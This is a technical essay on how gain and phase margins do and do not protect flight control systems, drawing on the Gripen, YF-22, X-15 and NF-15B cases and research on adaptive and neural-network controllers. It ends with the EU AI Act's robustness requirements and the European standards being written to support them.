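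Rate limiting affects an unstable airframe differently, because it reduces the gain that the airframe needs to stay stable. The earlier formula, L(s) = K e^(−sτ) / (s − a), gives an example with a growth rate a of 5 per second (about the X-29's at its worst), a delay τ of 0.03 seconds and K = 12.9. This loop has a phase margin of 47 degrees and stays stable if its gain falls by up to 8.2 dB or rises by up to 11.6 dB, so it meets a requirement of ±6 dB and ±45 degrees.

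The real part of L reaches −1.23 at 6.2 radians per second, or about one cycle per second. L has 140 degrees of phase lag there, and the rate limit adds the 40 degrees needed to reach 180 when the commanded speed peaks at 2.06 times the actuator's maximum. For a maximum of 50 degrees per second, this corresponds to commands of about ±17 degrees (the exact solution is about ±15). Smaller oscillations die out, and larger ones grow until the aircraft is out of control.

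Margins measured with small test signals would not reveal that threshold. A faster actuator would raise it in proportion but leave the gain and phase margins unchanged.

The example has no pilot. In a real aircraft, the pilot's commands and the stabilizing feedback move the same control surfaces, so large, fast stick movements can use up the surface rate that the feedback needs.

### The two Gripen crashes

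The JAS 39 Gripen is an aerodynamically unstable Swedish fighter built by Saab. Two of them crashed during development, in February 1989 and August 1993. The same test pilot was flying both times and survived.

The first crash began with turbulence from the side. According to AGARD's summary of a talk by two Saab engineers, Elgcrona and Kullberg, the control laws exaggerated the aircraft's tendency to roll when it slipped sideways, which made it very sensitive in roll. Once the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, an oscillation developed in roll and then in pitch. The designers had known before the flight that the aircraft was sensitive, but had not changed it in time. A parliamentary commission later concluded that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control system's problems in the years before the crash, according to FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens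 rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994).

Saab reduced the gain, which also made the aircraft less agile, and developed a criterion for how close the aircraft could come to the rate limit. It later changed the control laws again to make the aircraft more agile at low speed. Its assessment showed that full stick movements in roll and pitch could saturate the control surfaces and make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, but Saab decided to carry on.

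The second crash happened at an air display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, reconstructs it from the flight recorder. The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h, which he had flown at an angle of attack of 21.7 degrees, slightly above the display limit of 20. Above 20 degrees the automatic roll trim switched off, as designed, and he had to hold the stick 2 degrees to the right to keep the bank angle steady.

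To level the wings, the pilot moved the stick about as far as he had in rehearsal. Because the stick started 2 degrees to the right, it briefly reached its stop, and the roll acceleration was about 25 percent higher than in rehearsal. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level. He corrected to the left and pushed forward to lower the nose, and the control surfaces began moving at their maximum speed.

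From then on, the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. The pilot said afterwards that it felt like sitting on top of a ball. When he pulled back to level off, the stabilizing feedback was by then also pushing the nose up, which added to his command. About 2.5 seconds after he began the rollout, the aircraft was uncontrollable. He ejected within seven seconds of starting the rollout. The aircraft fell on a cycle path, and about 15 people reported injuries, most of them minor.

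The Gripen had a warning for control surfaces moving at maximum speed. Engineers had delayed all the warnings by one second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay affected each one. The pilot heard this warning about two seconds after the surfaces first reached maximum speed, when he no longer had enough control to act on it.

### What Saab knew about the margin

Before the 1993 crash, a Saab test engineer found in simulations that the control system's stability margin was low in one flight condition. A few full stick movements made the simulated aircraft depart from controlled flight. A test pilot repeated this with more difficulty but judged the margins sufficient, and the report form was marked "No action".

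A review group also discussed the finding and noted that frequency sweeps in the simulator had sent the aircraft out of control. But it argued that a sweep is unlike the way a pilot flies a precise task, and so is not a very good measure of the tendency to oscillate. The group meant to analyse the matter further and perhaps write a formal problem report, but nobody wrote one. Statens haverikommission thought it reasonable to assume that pilots would not normally fly like that, but that the finding deserved a deeper analysis given what Saab already knew about rate limiting.

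Saab's own simulations had shown that handling deteriorated sharply when the wing surfaces moved at their maximum speed for more than about 2 percent of the time. The ratings were then worse than 8 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (control will be lost).

This danger probably seemed remote in the simulator. Saab compared landings by three pilots in similar turbulence, and all three moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air. On Saab's measure of stick activity, one pilot scored 24 in flight and 7 in the simulator, and another scored 11 and 2. A rate limit that pilots rarely reached in the simulator could therefore be much easier to reach in flight.

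The aircraft that crashed also differed from the one Saab had validated. Its stick could move 9 degrees to each side instead of 7, and needed 20 percent less force than the stick in one of the test aircraft. The same force would therefore have moved the stick 25 percent further, which adds 1.9 dB to the gain of the pilot's loop without changing the margins of the stabilizing loops.

It is unclear whether the Gripen met the usual margins, because the board's public report gives no values in decibels or degrees and its technical report is secret. The "low" margin that the engineer found may have been a small gain or phase margin, or it may have meant that the aircraft was close to departing from controlled flight during large stick movements. If it was a gain or phase margin, people overrode a warning that it was low, so the Gripen is not an example of a good margin failing to protect an aircraft.

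### The YF-22 and a later Raptor

An F-22 fighter prototype crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in April 1992, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The Air Force's first explanation was that the aircraft had experienced "uncommanded oscillations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prototype F-22 Fighter Burns After Emergency Landing*.

According to AGARD, the aircraft was making its second low pass along the runway, and the pilot was hardly moving the stick. The oscillation began when he selected the landing gear. The surfaces reached their rate limit, and the recordings show the oscillation's frequency falling as its amplitude grew. The describing function predicts this, because a loop with more lag reaches 180 degrees of phase lag at a lower frequency. The pilot felt "disconnected from the stick" and knew that he had a control problem, but he did not know that his own corrections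 were sustaining it.

An unsigned post on a pilots' forum, *F-22 Prang at NAS Fallon, Nevada*, gives a more detailed sequence, in which moving the gear handle switched the aircraft to a different set of control laws while the stick was fully forward. To smooth the change, the computer added a nose-up correction that faded over four seconds. When the pilot let go of the stick 0.2 seconds later, the correction pitched the nose up unexpectedly. He pushed the stick fully forward for 0.3 seconds, with high-gain control laws now in effect, and the surfaces reached their rate limit. The post deserves less weight than the NATO account. The two differ slightly on how active the pilot was, but agree that the gear selection triggered the event.

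The gain and phase margins of the YF-22's control laws do not seem to be public. Even good margins in both sets of laws would not have guaranteed stability during the switch between them, since a margin describes a loop whose equations stay the same.

A volume from the National Academies Press sorts pilot-induced oscillations into three categories. In Category I, the aircraft behaves almost linearly. In Category II, the only important nonlinearity is a limit on the speed or position of a control surface. Category III covers anything more complicated. The Gripen's second crash is mostly Category II, while the YF-22 accident probably belongs in Category III if the forum account is right.

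The production aircraft, then called the F/A-22, had a similar problem in September 2004, when one flying at 500 knots crossed the wake of an F-16. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* describes a growing pitch oscillation during which the tail surfaces moved up and down at their maximum rate. The aircraft landed safely. Investigators blamed a deficiency in the flight control system, which had let the aircraft exceed its limits on angle of attack and g-force, according to the U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005). Engineers had known about the YF-22 accident for twelve years, so awareness of rate limiting was evidently not enough to prevent the 2004 oscillation.

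### A margin rule for the pilot's own loop

An aircraft can have excellent margins and still be hard to fly. For example, designers might add a filter that delays the stick signal by 0.2 seconds before it reaches the computer. The filter is outside the stabilizing loop, which runs from the sensor through the computer to the surface and back, so it does not change the margins, but the pilot sees every response 0.2 seconds later.

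The bandwidth criterion applies 6 dB and 45 degrees to the pilot's loop instead. Hoh, Mitchell and colleagues (1982), in *Proposed MIL Standard and Handbook*, included it in a draft of new military requirements for flying qualities. It uses the frequency response from the pilot's stick to the aircraft's pitch attitude, with the stabilizing loops working normally. Two frequencies matter:

- the frequency at which attitude lags the stick by 135 degrees, which leaves 45 degrees of phase margin
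- the frequency at which the gain is 6 dB higher than it is at ω₁₈₀, the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees.

The bandwidth is the lower of the two frequencies, and so the highest at which pilots can control the attitude by moving the stick in proportion to the error while keeping at least 45 degrees of phase margin and 6 dB of gain margin. The bandwidth criterion therefore measures how fast the pilot can control the attitude with a fixed margin, whereas the flight control specification measures how much margin a given loop has.

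The supporting data come from flight experiments. In one set, which Neal and Smith reported in 1970, pilots flew a modified T-33 jet trainer that could imitate fighters with different control systems, and rated each configuration. Hoh and colleagues compared the average ratings with bandwidth. This evidence is much stronger than any evidence for the 6 dB gain margin and 45 degree phase margin in MIL-F-9490D, because the experimenters flew bad configurations as well as good ones.

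But bandwidth alone does not explain the ratings. One T-33 configuration had a bandwidth of 2.7 radians per second and an average rating of 4.1, on the border between the best and middle levels of flying qualities. Another had a bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second but fell in the worst of the three levels.

Phase delay helps to separate such cases. It measures how quickly the lag keeps growing beyond ω₁₈₀:

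phase delay = (lag at 2ω₁₈₀ − 180°) × (π/180°) ÷ 2ω₁₈₀.

In an invented example, two aircraft have attitude responses of the form e^(−sτ) / (s(Ts + 1)), where T is the time constant of a gradual lag and τ is a pure delay.

| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual lag, T | 0.3 s | 0.05 s |
| Pure delay, τ | 0.05 s | 0.25 s |
| Bandwidth | 2.6 rad/s | 2.6 rad/s |
| ω₁₈₀ | 7.9 rad/s | 5.3 rad/s |
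| Phase delay | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| Gain the pilot can add before the loop oscillates | 16 dB | 6.3 dB |

The last row is for a pilot who is using the full bandwidth. That pilot could react six times as strongly in aircraft A before the loop became unstable, but only twice as strongly in aircraft B. A startled pilot close to the ground may well react twice as strongly.

Flight tests do not always reveal that an aircraft is prone to pilot-induced oscillation. Hoh and colleagues reproduce recordings of two landings with the same configuration, in which the pilot had the same task of correcting an approach that was 75 feet off to the side and 50 feet off in height. No oscillation occurred in the first landing, but one developed at touchdown in the second.

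### Other handling requirements, and disputes about them

Another military specification, MIL-F-8785C, covers flying qualities and had already addressed both delay and surface speed. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (Moorhouse and Woodcock, 1982) describes limits on how late the aircraft may respond to the stick and supports them with plots of pilot ratings against delay. A new paragraph on control margin in the specification also required surfaces to have enough travel, speed and force. Control margin is a margin of capability, not a gain margin measured in decibels.

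Specialists still disagreed about which criterion to trust. At the Turin workshop, several speakers favoured phase delay, partly because it can capture how rate limiting changes the shape of the frequency response. But when someone applied the available criteria to an oscillation of the T-38 trainer, the results varied and started an argument. AGARD concluded that each criterion seemed to work for its inventor but cause problems for everyone else, and that none covered every case.

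One dispute concerned a modified F-15. A method devised by Ralph Smith had predicted trouble, but a demanding flight task had not revealed any. When Dave Moorhouse reexamined the flight data after the workshop, he found the undesirable behaviour that Smith had reported.

An aircraft can handle poorly without oscillating dangerously. Before the Gripen, Saab flew an experimental fly-by-wire version of its Viggen fighter. Long delays gave it mediocre or poor handling, but it never reached its rate limits or suffered a pilot-induced oscillation.

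The YF-16, the prototype of the F-16, is harder to classify. It made an unplanned first flight in January 1974 after it began rolling from side to side during a fast taxi test. AGARD lists it among the aircraft whose problem was identified before the flight trials, and among those in which rate limiting played a part. Its margins at the time do not seem to be public, so the stick-filter example and the T-33 ratings are better evidence that an aircraft can have large stability margins and terrible pilot ratings.

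### Whether the margins gave false assurance

A critic could argue that meeting the margin requirements makes people think a control system is safe when one large stick movement could still cause an accident. Moorhouse, speaking as a manager, told the workshop that part of the problem was the search for a yes-or-no answer. A table of required decibels gives such an answer, which is easier to act on than a disagreement between specialists.

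Defenders of the requirements can reply that the margins are not to blame for the Gripen accidents, because nobody designed them to cover saturated actuators or startled pilots. MIL-F-9490D separately required contractors to include major nonlinearities in their analysis, and other specifications covered the aircraft's handling.

The reply is right about what the margins mean, but it depends on someone checking what they leave out. Before the 1993 crash, Saab's validation included no special tests, such as frequency sweeps, to look for tasks that could lead to a pilot-induced oscillation. Statens haverikommission also observed that most of the numerical values in US military specifications describe an aircraft whose pilot is not actively in the control loop. Some aircraft cannot do the job well despite meeting those values, and aircraft that miss them often can.

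The record gives only limited support to the claim that margins gave false assurance. There is no published margin of at least 6 dB and 45 degrees that anyone relied on for the YF-22 or in either Gripen crash. In the Gripen's case, the false assurance came mostly from a belief about how pilots would behave.

Most of the remedies have also been separate from the margins. French officials told the Swedish board that they recorded pilots' control movements in the simulator, then replayed them automatically throughout the Rafale fighter's flight envelope. Wherever a control surface came near a physical limit, engineers changed the software to restrict the pilot's command. The French accepted somewhat lower performance as a result, and reported no pilot-induced oscillations on the Rafale.

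Another remedy makes the surface reverse as soon as the command does, even if the surface has not caught up with the command. This removes most of the lag in the first table and leaves only the loss of gain. In German flight experiments in 1992, a pilot-induced oscillation occurred without this logic but not with it. The logic left the surface out of line with the command, so the engineers had to bring it back gently. FlightGlobal reports that Saab adopted a similar approach for the Gripen, with 11 filters across pitch, roll and yaw.

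These accidents are also not enough to judge how well the margin requirement works overall, because investigators do not write reports on aircraft that flew without oscillating after a designer lowered a gain to reach 6 dB. The 1977 check on the YF-17 and C-5A did not provide the missing evidence.

Participants at the workshop said that pilots often do not recognize a pilot-induced oscillation, or do not report it because they expect to be blamed. The organizers suspected that most cases in service go unreported. Without a complete count, it is impossible to compare how often these oscillations occur in aircraft with large margins and in aircraft with small ones.

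## Margins for adaptive and neural-network flight controllers

An adaptive controller changes its own equations in flight, usually by adjusting its feedback gains until the aircraft responds as intended. The loop transfer function L can therefore change from second to second, so there is no fixed L from which to read the gain and phase margins.

Many aircraft already change their gains in flight without this problem. Under gain scheduling, engineers calculate sets of gains in advance, and the computer selects one according to speed and altitude. Each set is fixed, so it has its own L and its own margins. But engineers can't calculate a set for every way an aircraft might be damaged, which is the main reason for wanting a controller that learns. Jacklin (2008) wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that for such controllers the two margins "have no meaning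 because the system is never constant".

### A model-reference example

In model-reference adaptive control, the computer simulates an ideal response, called the reference model, and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference between that response and the aircraft's. The example below simplifies one from *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, by Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues.

Suppose that a deviation x of an unstable airframe grows at a rate of 1 per second, and that the controller should make the aircraft follow the pilot's command r in the same way as a stable reference model xₘ:

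- reference model: dxₘ/dt = −xₘ + r
- airframe: dx/dt = x + u
- controller: u = r − 2x − θx
- learning rule: dθ/dt = Γx(x − xₘ).

The controller learns θ at a rate set by the adaptation gain Γ. The fixed gain of 2 is already correct here, so no adaptation is needed.

The learning rule still affects the loop. For small differences between x and xₘ, it behaves like an extra integrator with a gain γ, which is Γ multiplied by the average of x² over a short period. The loop transfer function is then approximately

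L(s) = (2 + γ/s) / (s − 1).

If the pilot's command is a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 1 radian per second, x² averages one quarter, and the margins are as follows.

| Adaptation gain Γ | Crossover frequency | Phase margin | Time-delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 1.73 rad/s | 60° | 0.60 s |
| 1 | 1.74 rad/s | 56° | 0.56 s |
| 10 | 2.10 rad/s | 34° | 0.28 s |
| 100 | 5.15 rad/s | 11° | 0.04 s |

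The gain margin does not reveal this, because at every value of Γ the linearised loop remains stable under any increase in gain and any reduction of less than half.

The phase margin also depends on the pilot's command. With Γ at 10, linearising the loop in steady flight, where x is close to zero, gives a phase margin of 60 degrees. The sine-wave command reduces it to 34 degrees, and a command twice as large reduces it to 18 degrees, with a time-delay margin of only 0.09 seconds.

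A linearised margin can be too optimistic even when it is calculated for the right moment. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a controller with a small modelling error to correct and Γ set to 1. The linearised loop had a time-delay margin of 0.591 seconds over the first second, almost the same as without learning, but the simulated system reached the edge of instability at a delay of about 0.407 seconds.

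### The X-15 accident

The hypersonic X-15 rocket plane was one of the first aircraft with an adaptive controller. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, only the third X-15, X-15-3, had both this system and advanced pilot displays. It went out of control on 15 November 1967 at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, and its pilot, Michael Adams, was killed.

An electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment started the X-15 accident, and the adaptive system contributed to it, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. In The Aviationist's account, *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017), the aircraft drifted off heading and entered a spin. Adams, the pilot, recovered into an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7, but as the air thickened, the adaptive system set off a pitching oscillation that grew until the aircraft broke up.

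Control surfaces become more effective in denser air, so a controller has to lower its gain to keep the loop gain constant. Adaptive controllers are designed to handle this kind of change. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the X-15's behaviour with a nonlinear simulation and a detailed model of its MH-96 controller, which supports the view that the controller contributed to that behaviour.

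The X-15 accident is only one case, and it had several causes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls it the only flight accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. But few crewed vehicles have flown with such systems, so the lack of other crew deaths does not show that they are safe.

### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

NASA later tested a neural network on a heavily modified F-15, the NF-15B. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the loss of a bomber in 1984 as an example of what the project hoped to prevent. The crew changed the angle of the wings without moving fuel to compensate, and the aircraft became less stable than its fixed control system could handle.

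The NF-15B's network multiplied each of its inputs, such as the pitch-rate error, by an adjustable weight and added the results to the command from a conventional controller. Every 0.0125 seconds, a learning rule changed the weights to reduce the difference between the aircraft and a reference model. Errors below a set threshold, called a dead zone, had no effect, so the network did not constantly adapt to trivial errors.

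NASA ran the network on a single research processor and put limits and safety monitors on a separate flight-critical processor, so that safety did not depend on the network alone. The engineers also limited the size of the network's weights.

In one set of flights, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to angle of attack. They measured the pitch loop's margins with the neural network on and off. A more negative canard setting means a less stable aircraft, and the gain margins are how far the gain can fall before the loop becomes unstable.

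| Canard setting | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB, 47.3° | 6.3 dB, 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB, 41.3° | 6.5 dB, 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB, 27.6° | 4.6 dB, 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB, 17.4° | 5.0 dB, 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB, 12.4° | Not flown |

At −1.50, the network restored 3.3 dB of gain margin and almost 29 degrees of phase margin, but only the first two settings reached both 6 dB and 45 degrees.

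To get these margins, Bosworth had to treat the network as if it were not learning. Bosworth fixed each weight at its average during the pilot's frequency sweep, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Calculations with weights from other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable.

The network's weights did not settle, especially when the aircraft was very unstable. When the engineers repeated the frequency sweep at −1.50 without resetting the network, it kept raising the loop gain. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but its high-frequency margin against further gain increases shrank. Bosworth warned that this could eventually excite a structural vibration. The problem would not appear in the table, which lists only low-frequency margins.

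The cause was the learning rule, which was designed only to reduce error. The network had no measurement of its margins, so it would not respond to a shrinking margin until oscillations had begun. Bosworth suggested including the margin in the learning rule, or making the reference model less demanding so that the network needed less gain.

A second set of flights simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With the stabilator jammed, pushing or pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale.

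With the network on, pitch control generally improved, but one pilot had a pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In two of his three tests he rated precise roll control 7, worse than the 3 or 4 he had given precise control of the jammed aircraft without the network. A single weight that fed roll signals into the pitch controls caused most of the problem. A larger value of another weight would have corrected it, but the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond but might have made it too sensitive.

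The pilots were also adapting. Without the network, one of them rated the jammed aircraft 5 for precise control on his first attempt and 3 on a later one. That makes it harder to tell how much of any change in the ratings came from the network.

Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe NASA's later flight experiments with three simpler adaptive controllers. The simplest learned only one parameter in pitch and one in roll.

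### The time-delay margin as a substitute

Even if an adaptive loop has no fixed loop transfer function L, engineers can find how much extra delay it tolerates. They can add a delay to a simulation and increase it until the aircraft is about to become unstable, without needing a frequency response.

In 2009, Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues proposed this time-delay margin as one of several metrics in *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control*. They also considered extending the gain margin to adaptive control, and showed that under ideal conditions an adaptive system has at least the gain margin of its reference model. But adding a gain is mathematically equivalent to changing the learning rate, so the gain margin no longer means what it does for a fixed controller. They accepted ordinary gain and phase margins only when the learning had stopped or settled.

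For a nonlinear system, engineers have to decide what counts as instability. Stepanyan and colleagues suggest, as an example, increasing the delay until the response is twice as large as it was without the delay. The resulting margin depends on that threshold, the manoeuvre, and where in the loop the delay is.

They demonstrated the metric on a simulated transport aircraft that had lost the outer 26 percent of its left wing. The aircraft recovered to level flight, turned and then descended.

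| Adaptation gain | Time-delay margin | Margin with 0.07 s of delay already present | Peak tracking error, relative to the reference response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.199 s | 0.129 s | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.090 s | 0.020 s | 0.44 |

Raising the adaptation gain from 50 to 200 reduced the delay margin by more than half. With 0.07 seconds of delay already in the system, the higher-gain controller could tolerate only another 0.02 seconds. The peak error did not fall, although designers normally expect faster learning to reduce it. Stepanyan and colleagues thought the learned parameters' starting values might explain this.

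A simulated margin applies only to the cases simulated. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argued that simulation would not be enough for adaptive control to gain acceptance, and looked for a formula. One earlier analytical method was so conservative that the margin it gave for a simple system was at least a thousand times smaller than the simulated one. For the example described earlier, their own formula gave an average of about 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.41 in simulation. That estimate is on the safe side in this case and still close enough to be useful. However, the formula approximates the learning rule over short periods, and they tested it on a system with only one state variable.

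Because the delay margin depends on the adaptation gain Γ multiplied by the average of x², the flight computer could reduce Γ during large manoeuvres to keep the margin roughly constant. The controller would then adapt more slowly, possibly when the aircraft most needed it to adapt.

Other researchers have tried to make the controller itself easier to analyse. Nguyen's *Verifiable Adaptive Control with Analytical Stability Margins by Optimal Control Modification* describes a learning rule that makes the loop approach a fixed linear system when learning is fast, so engineers can calculate a lower bound on the loop's delay margin. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues proposed L1 adaptive control as a way to close some of the gaps in certification. This method filters the learned correction before it reaches the control surfaces.

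Researchers have also used the delay margin to compare designs on a common basis. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues tuned seven adaptive controllers to the same delay metric on an undamaged aircraft, then compared their performance under damage and failures. This is fairer than letting each designer choose a learning rate, but it does not establish how much delay margin a certified aircraft should have.

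### What stood in the way of certification

Adaptive controllers were hard to certify for reasons besides the missing margin. Jacklin reviewed DO-178B, the standard the FAA used for airborne software, and judged that 6 of its 25 main topics were harder to satisfy for an adaptive controller. These included defining what the software should do and writing tests to show that it does it. Software reviews and most of the other paperwork were no harder than usual.

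Ten years later, Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace, and listed five gaps based on Jacklin's paper:

- a lack of design requirements for adaptive controllers
- the difficulty of proving that they are stable
- the lack of standard high-fidelity simulations for comparing them
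- a need for tools that monitor the controller in flight
- the lack of an accepted certification plan.

Adaptive controllers often come with a stability proof, usually by Lyapunov's method, in which the designer finds a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases as the system moves. Jacklin objected that such a proof does not show how close the system is to instability or how quickly the controller learns. The proof also relies on a model of the aircraft, which may be wrong after damage. A proof that only specialists can follow may also fail to persuade a certification official.

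Testing every case is impractical because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Jacklin suggested either limiting what the adaptive controller is meant to do, so that engineers can test it thoroughly, or adding tools that monitor its condition during flight.

Some specialists thought there was a more basic problem than missing metrics. In a study of intelligent and adaptive software, Rockwell Collins and SIFT observed that civil certification assumes engineers can fully specify and verify a system's behaviour before it operates. Rushby, in *Certifying for the Unexpected*, described adaptive systems as an extreme case of "delayed binding", in which the software's final configuration is settled later than usual. On this view, an agreed delay margin would help engineers compare controllers, but officials would still have to approve the software before its final configuration was settled.

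### Networks trained before flight

If a neural network stops learning before takeoff, its weights are fixed in flight, so engineers can linearise it around a steady flight condition and read the margins from the loop transfer function L as usual. But because the network is nonlinear, its effective gain can change with the size of the signal. Margins for small movements may therefore not hold for large ones, which is also true of a rate-limited actuator.

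Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, developed a training method that guarantees a disk margin, which measures how much simultaneous change in gain and phase the control loop can tolerate and stay stable.

Their method alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to increase a reward) adjusts the network. Then a program checks whether the new network has the required margin. If the program cannot certify the network, it replaces the weights with nearby ones that it can certify.

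The check has to cover every signal the network might receive. Junnarkar and colleagues use the fact that each artificial neuron's output lies between zero and its input, and its slope between zero and one. The program searches for an energy-like quantity that proves the loop stable for every function within the zero-to-input limits and every permitted change in the controlled system. If it finds one, the guarantee holds for signals of any size that the model covers, even if the permitted change varies with time.

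Junnarkar and colleagues tested a controller with two internal state variables and 16 artificial neurons on a simulated cart with a flexible rod on top. They required a disk margin of α = 0.353, which guarantees at least 3 dB of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin. These are the lowest values in the 1975 military table, where they apply only to slow modes at limit airspeed. The table of rewards shows approximate averages over three training runs, out of a maximum of 4,000.

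| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks without the margin requirement (two types) | None | 3,000 |
| Neural network with the margin requirement | 3 dB, 20° | 2,250 |
| Linear controller with the same requirement | 3 dB, 20° | 1,500 |

The guarantee reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still scored 50 percent higher than the linear controller. Part of that reduction may occur because the program rejects any network it cannot certify, even if the network is robust. Junnarkar and colleagues do not report the margins of the unconstrained networks, so some of those may have been robust without a guarantee.

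The guarantee is also limited to a simplified model with a rigid rod, while the training simulation let the rod bend. It therefore covers the real rod only if the effect of bending stays within the permitted change. The rigid model has two state variables, far fewer than a model of a flexible aircraft, so the experiment shows that the method works but not that it would scale to an airliner.

More recent work often gives a different kind of stability guarantee. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) certifies networks after training, whatever the training method. A network passes if a program can prove that the closed loop returns to its steady state at a specified rate. If it fails, designers can retrain it with a penalty for failing the test. Passing proves that the modelled loop is stable but doesn't establish a gain or phase margin.

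Another approach restricts which gains the learning program can choose. In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026), the program picks from a table of gain sets that each stabilize the quadrotor, and it must keep each one for a minimum time. Engineers could calculate the margins of every set before flight, as they do for ordinary gain scheduling. Those margins would not cover switching between sets, which is why the minimum time matters.

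*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) limits the learned controller's authority, much as NASA limited the weights on the NF-15B. In simulations of an F-18 recovering from a loss of control, a conventional robust controller worked alongside the learned one, and a filter capped the learned commands and enforced the control surfaces' position and rate limits. The paper's proof relates the gain the robust controller needs to the size of the learning error and outside disturbances. The proof also allows for saturated actuators, but it gives a region the aircraft will stay within, so an engineer could not compare the result directly with a requirement of 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin.

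## What robustness rules for AI now specify

No law or published standard on the robustness of AI sets a number comparable to 6 dB or 45 degrees. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness without defining it. The international standards describe how to measure robustness but let the developer choose the passing value. The AI company Anthropic published a numerical safety buffer in 2023 but acknowledged about a year later that it could not measure the buffer reliably.

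MIL-F-9490D specifies which changes a control loop must survive (the perturbation set), how large those changes are, how the contractor demonstrates compliance, and who judges the result. Most current rules for AI specify some of these, but not how large the changes are.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in machines or software that screens job applicants. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of robustness, so it is unclear whether a provider that has reached that level must make its system more resilient if it can.

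The article covers attacks that tamper with the training data or a pre-trained component, extract confidential information, or use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. But it doesn't specify how strong an attack the system has to withstand. A provider testing an image classifier can't tell from the article whether it's enough to test changes to one pixel or whether it has to test changes to a thousand.

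Article 15 also mentions feedback loops, in which the biased outputs of a system that keeps learning after its release can become part of its later inputs. These differ from the feedback loops that concern flight control engineers. Providers must eliminate the risk of such biased feedback or reduce it as far as possible, but the article again sets no numerical limit.

Providers must declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13, on transparency, also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness for which the system was tested. The system may therefore come with a robustness figure, but the provider chooses that figure. To make such figures more comparable, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

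Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will check their own compliance. Products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, will have their AI assessed in the same process.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 of the Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and to provide adequate cybersecurity, but it sets no passing score.

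### The European standards behind Article 15

FAA guidance supplies the numerical stability margin that the US flutter rule lacks, and harmonised standards are meant to play roughly the same role for the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirement.

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, including one on robustness. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes a draft on accuracy and robustness whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists a transparency standard under the same draft number, and none of the European titles on the sheet mentions robustness. The sheet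 covers only major standards, so the committee may have renumbered the robustness draft rather than dropped it.

The sheet does list one published standard written specifically for the Act, EN 18286, but it covers quality management.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. The committee would then address any comments from that consultation in the next version. If the robustness standard contains a number and reviewers object to it, the first edition could still include it.

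Companies do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the standards before they had to comply.

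### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

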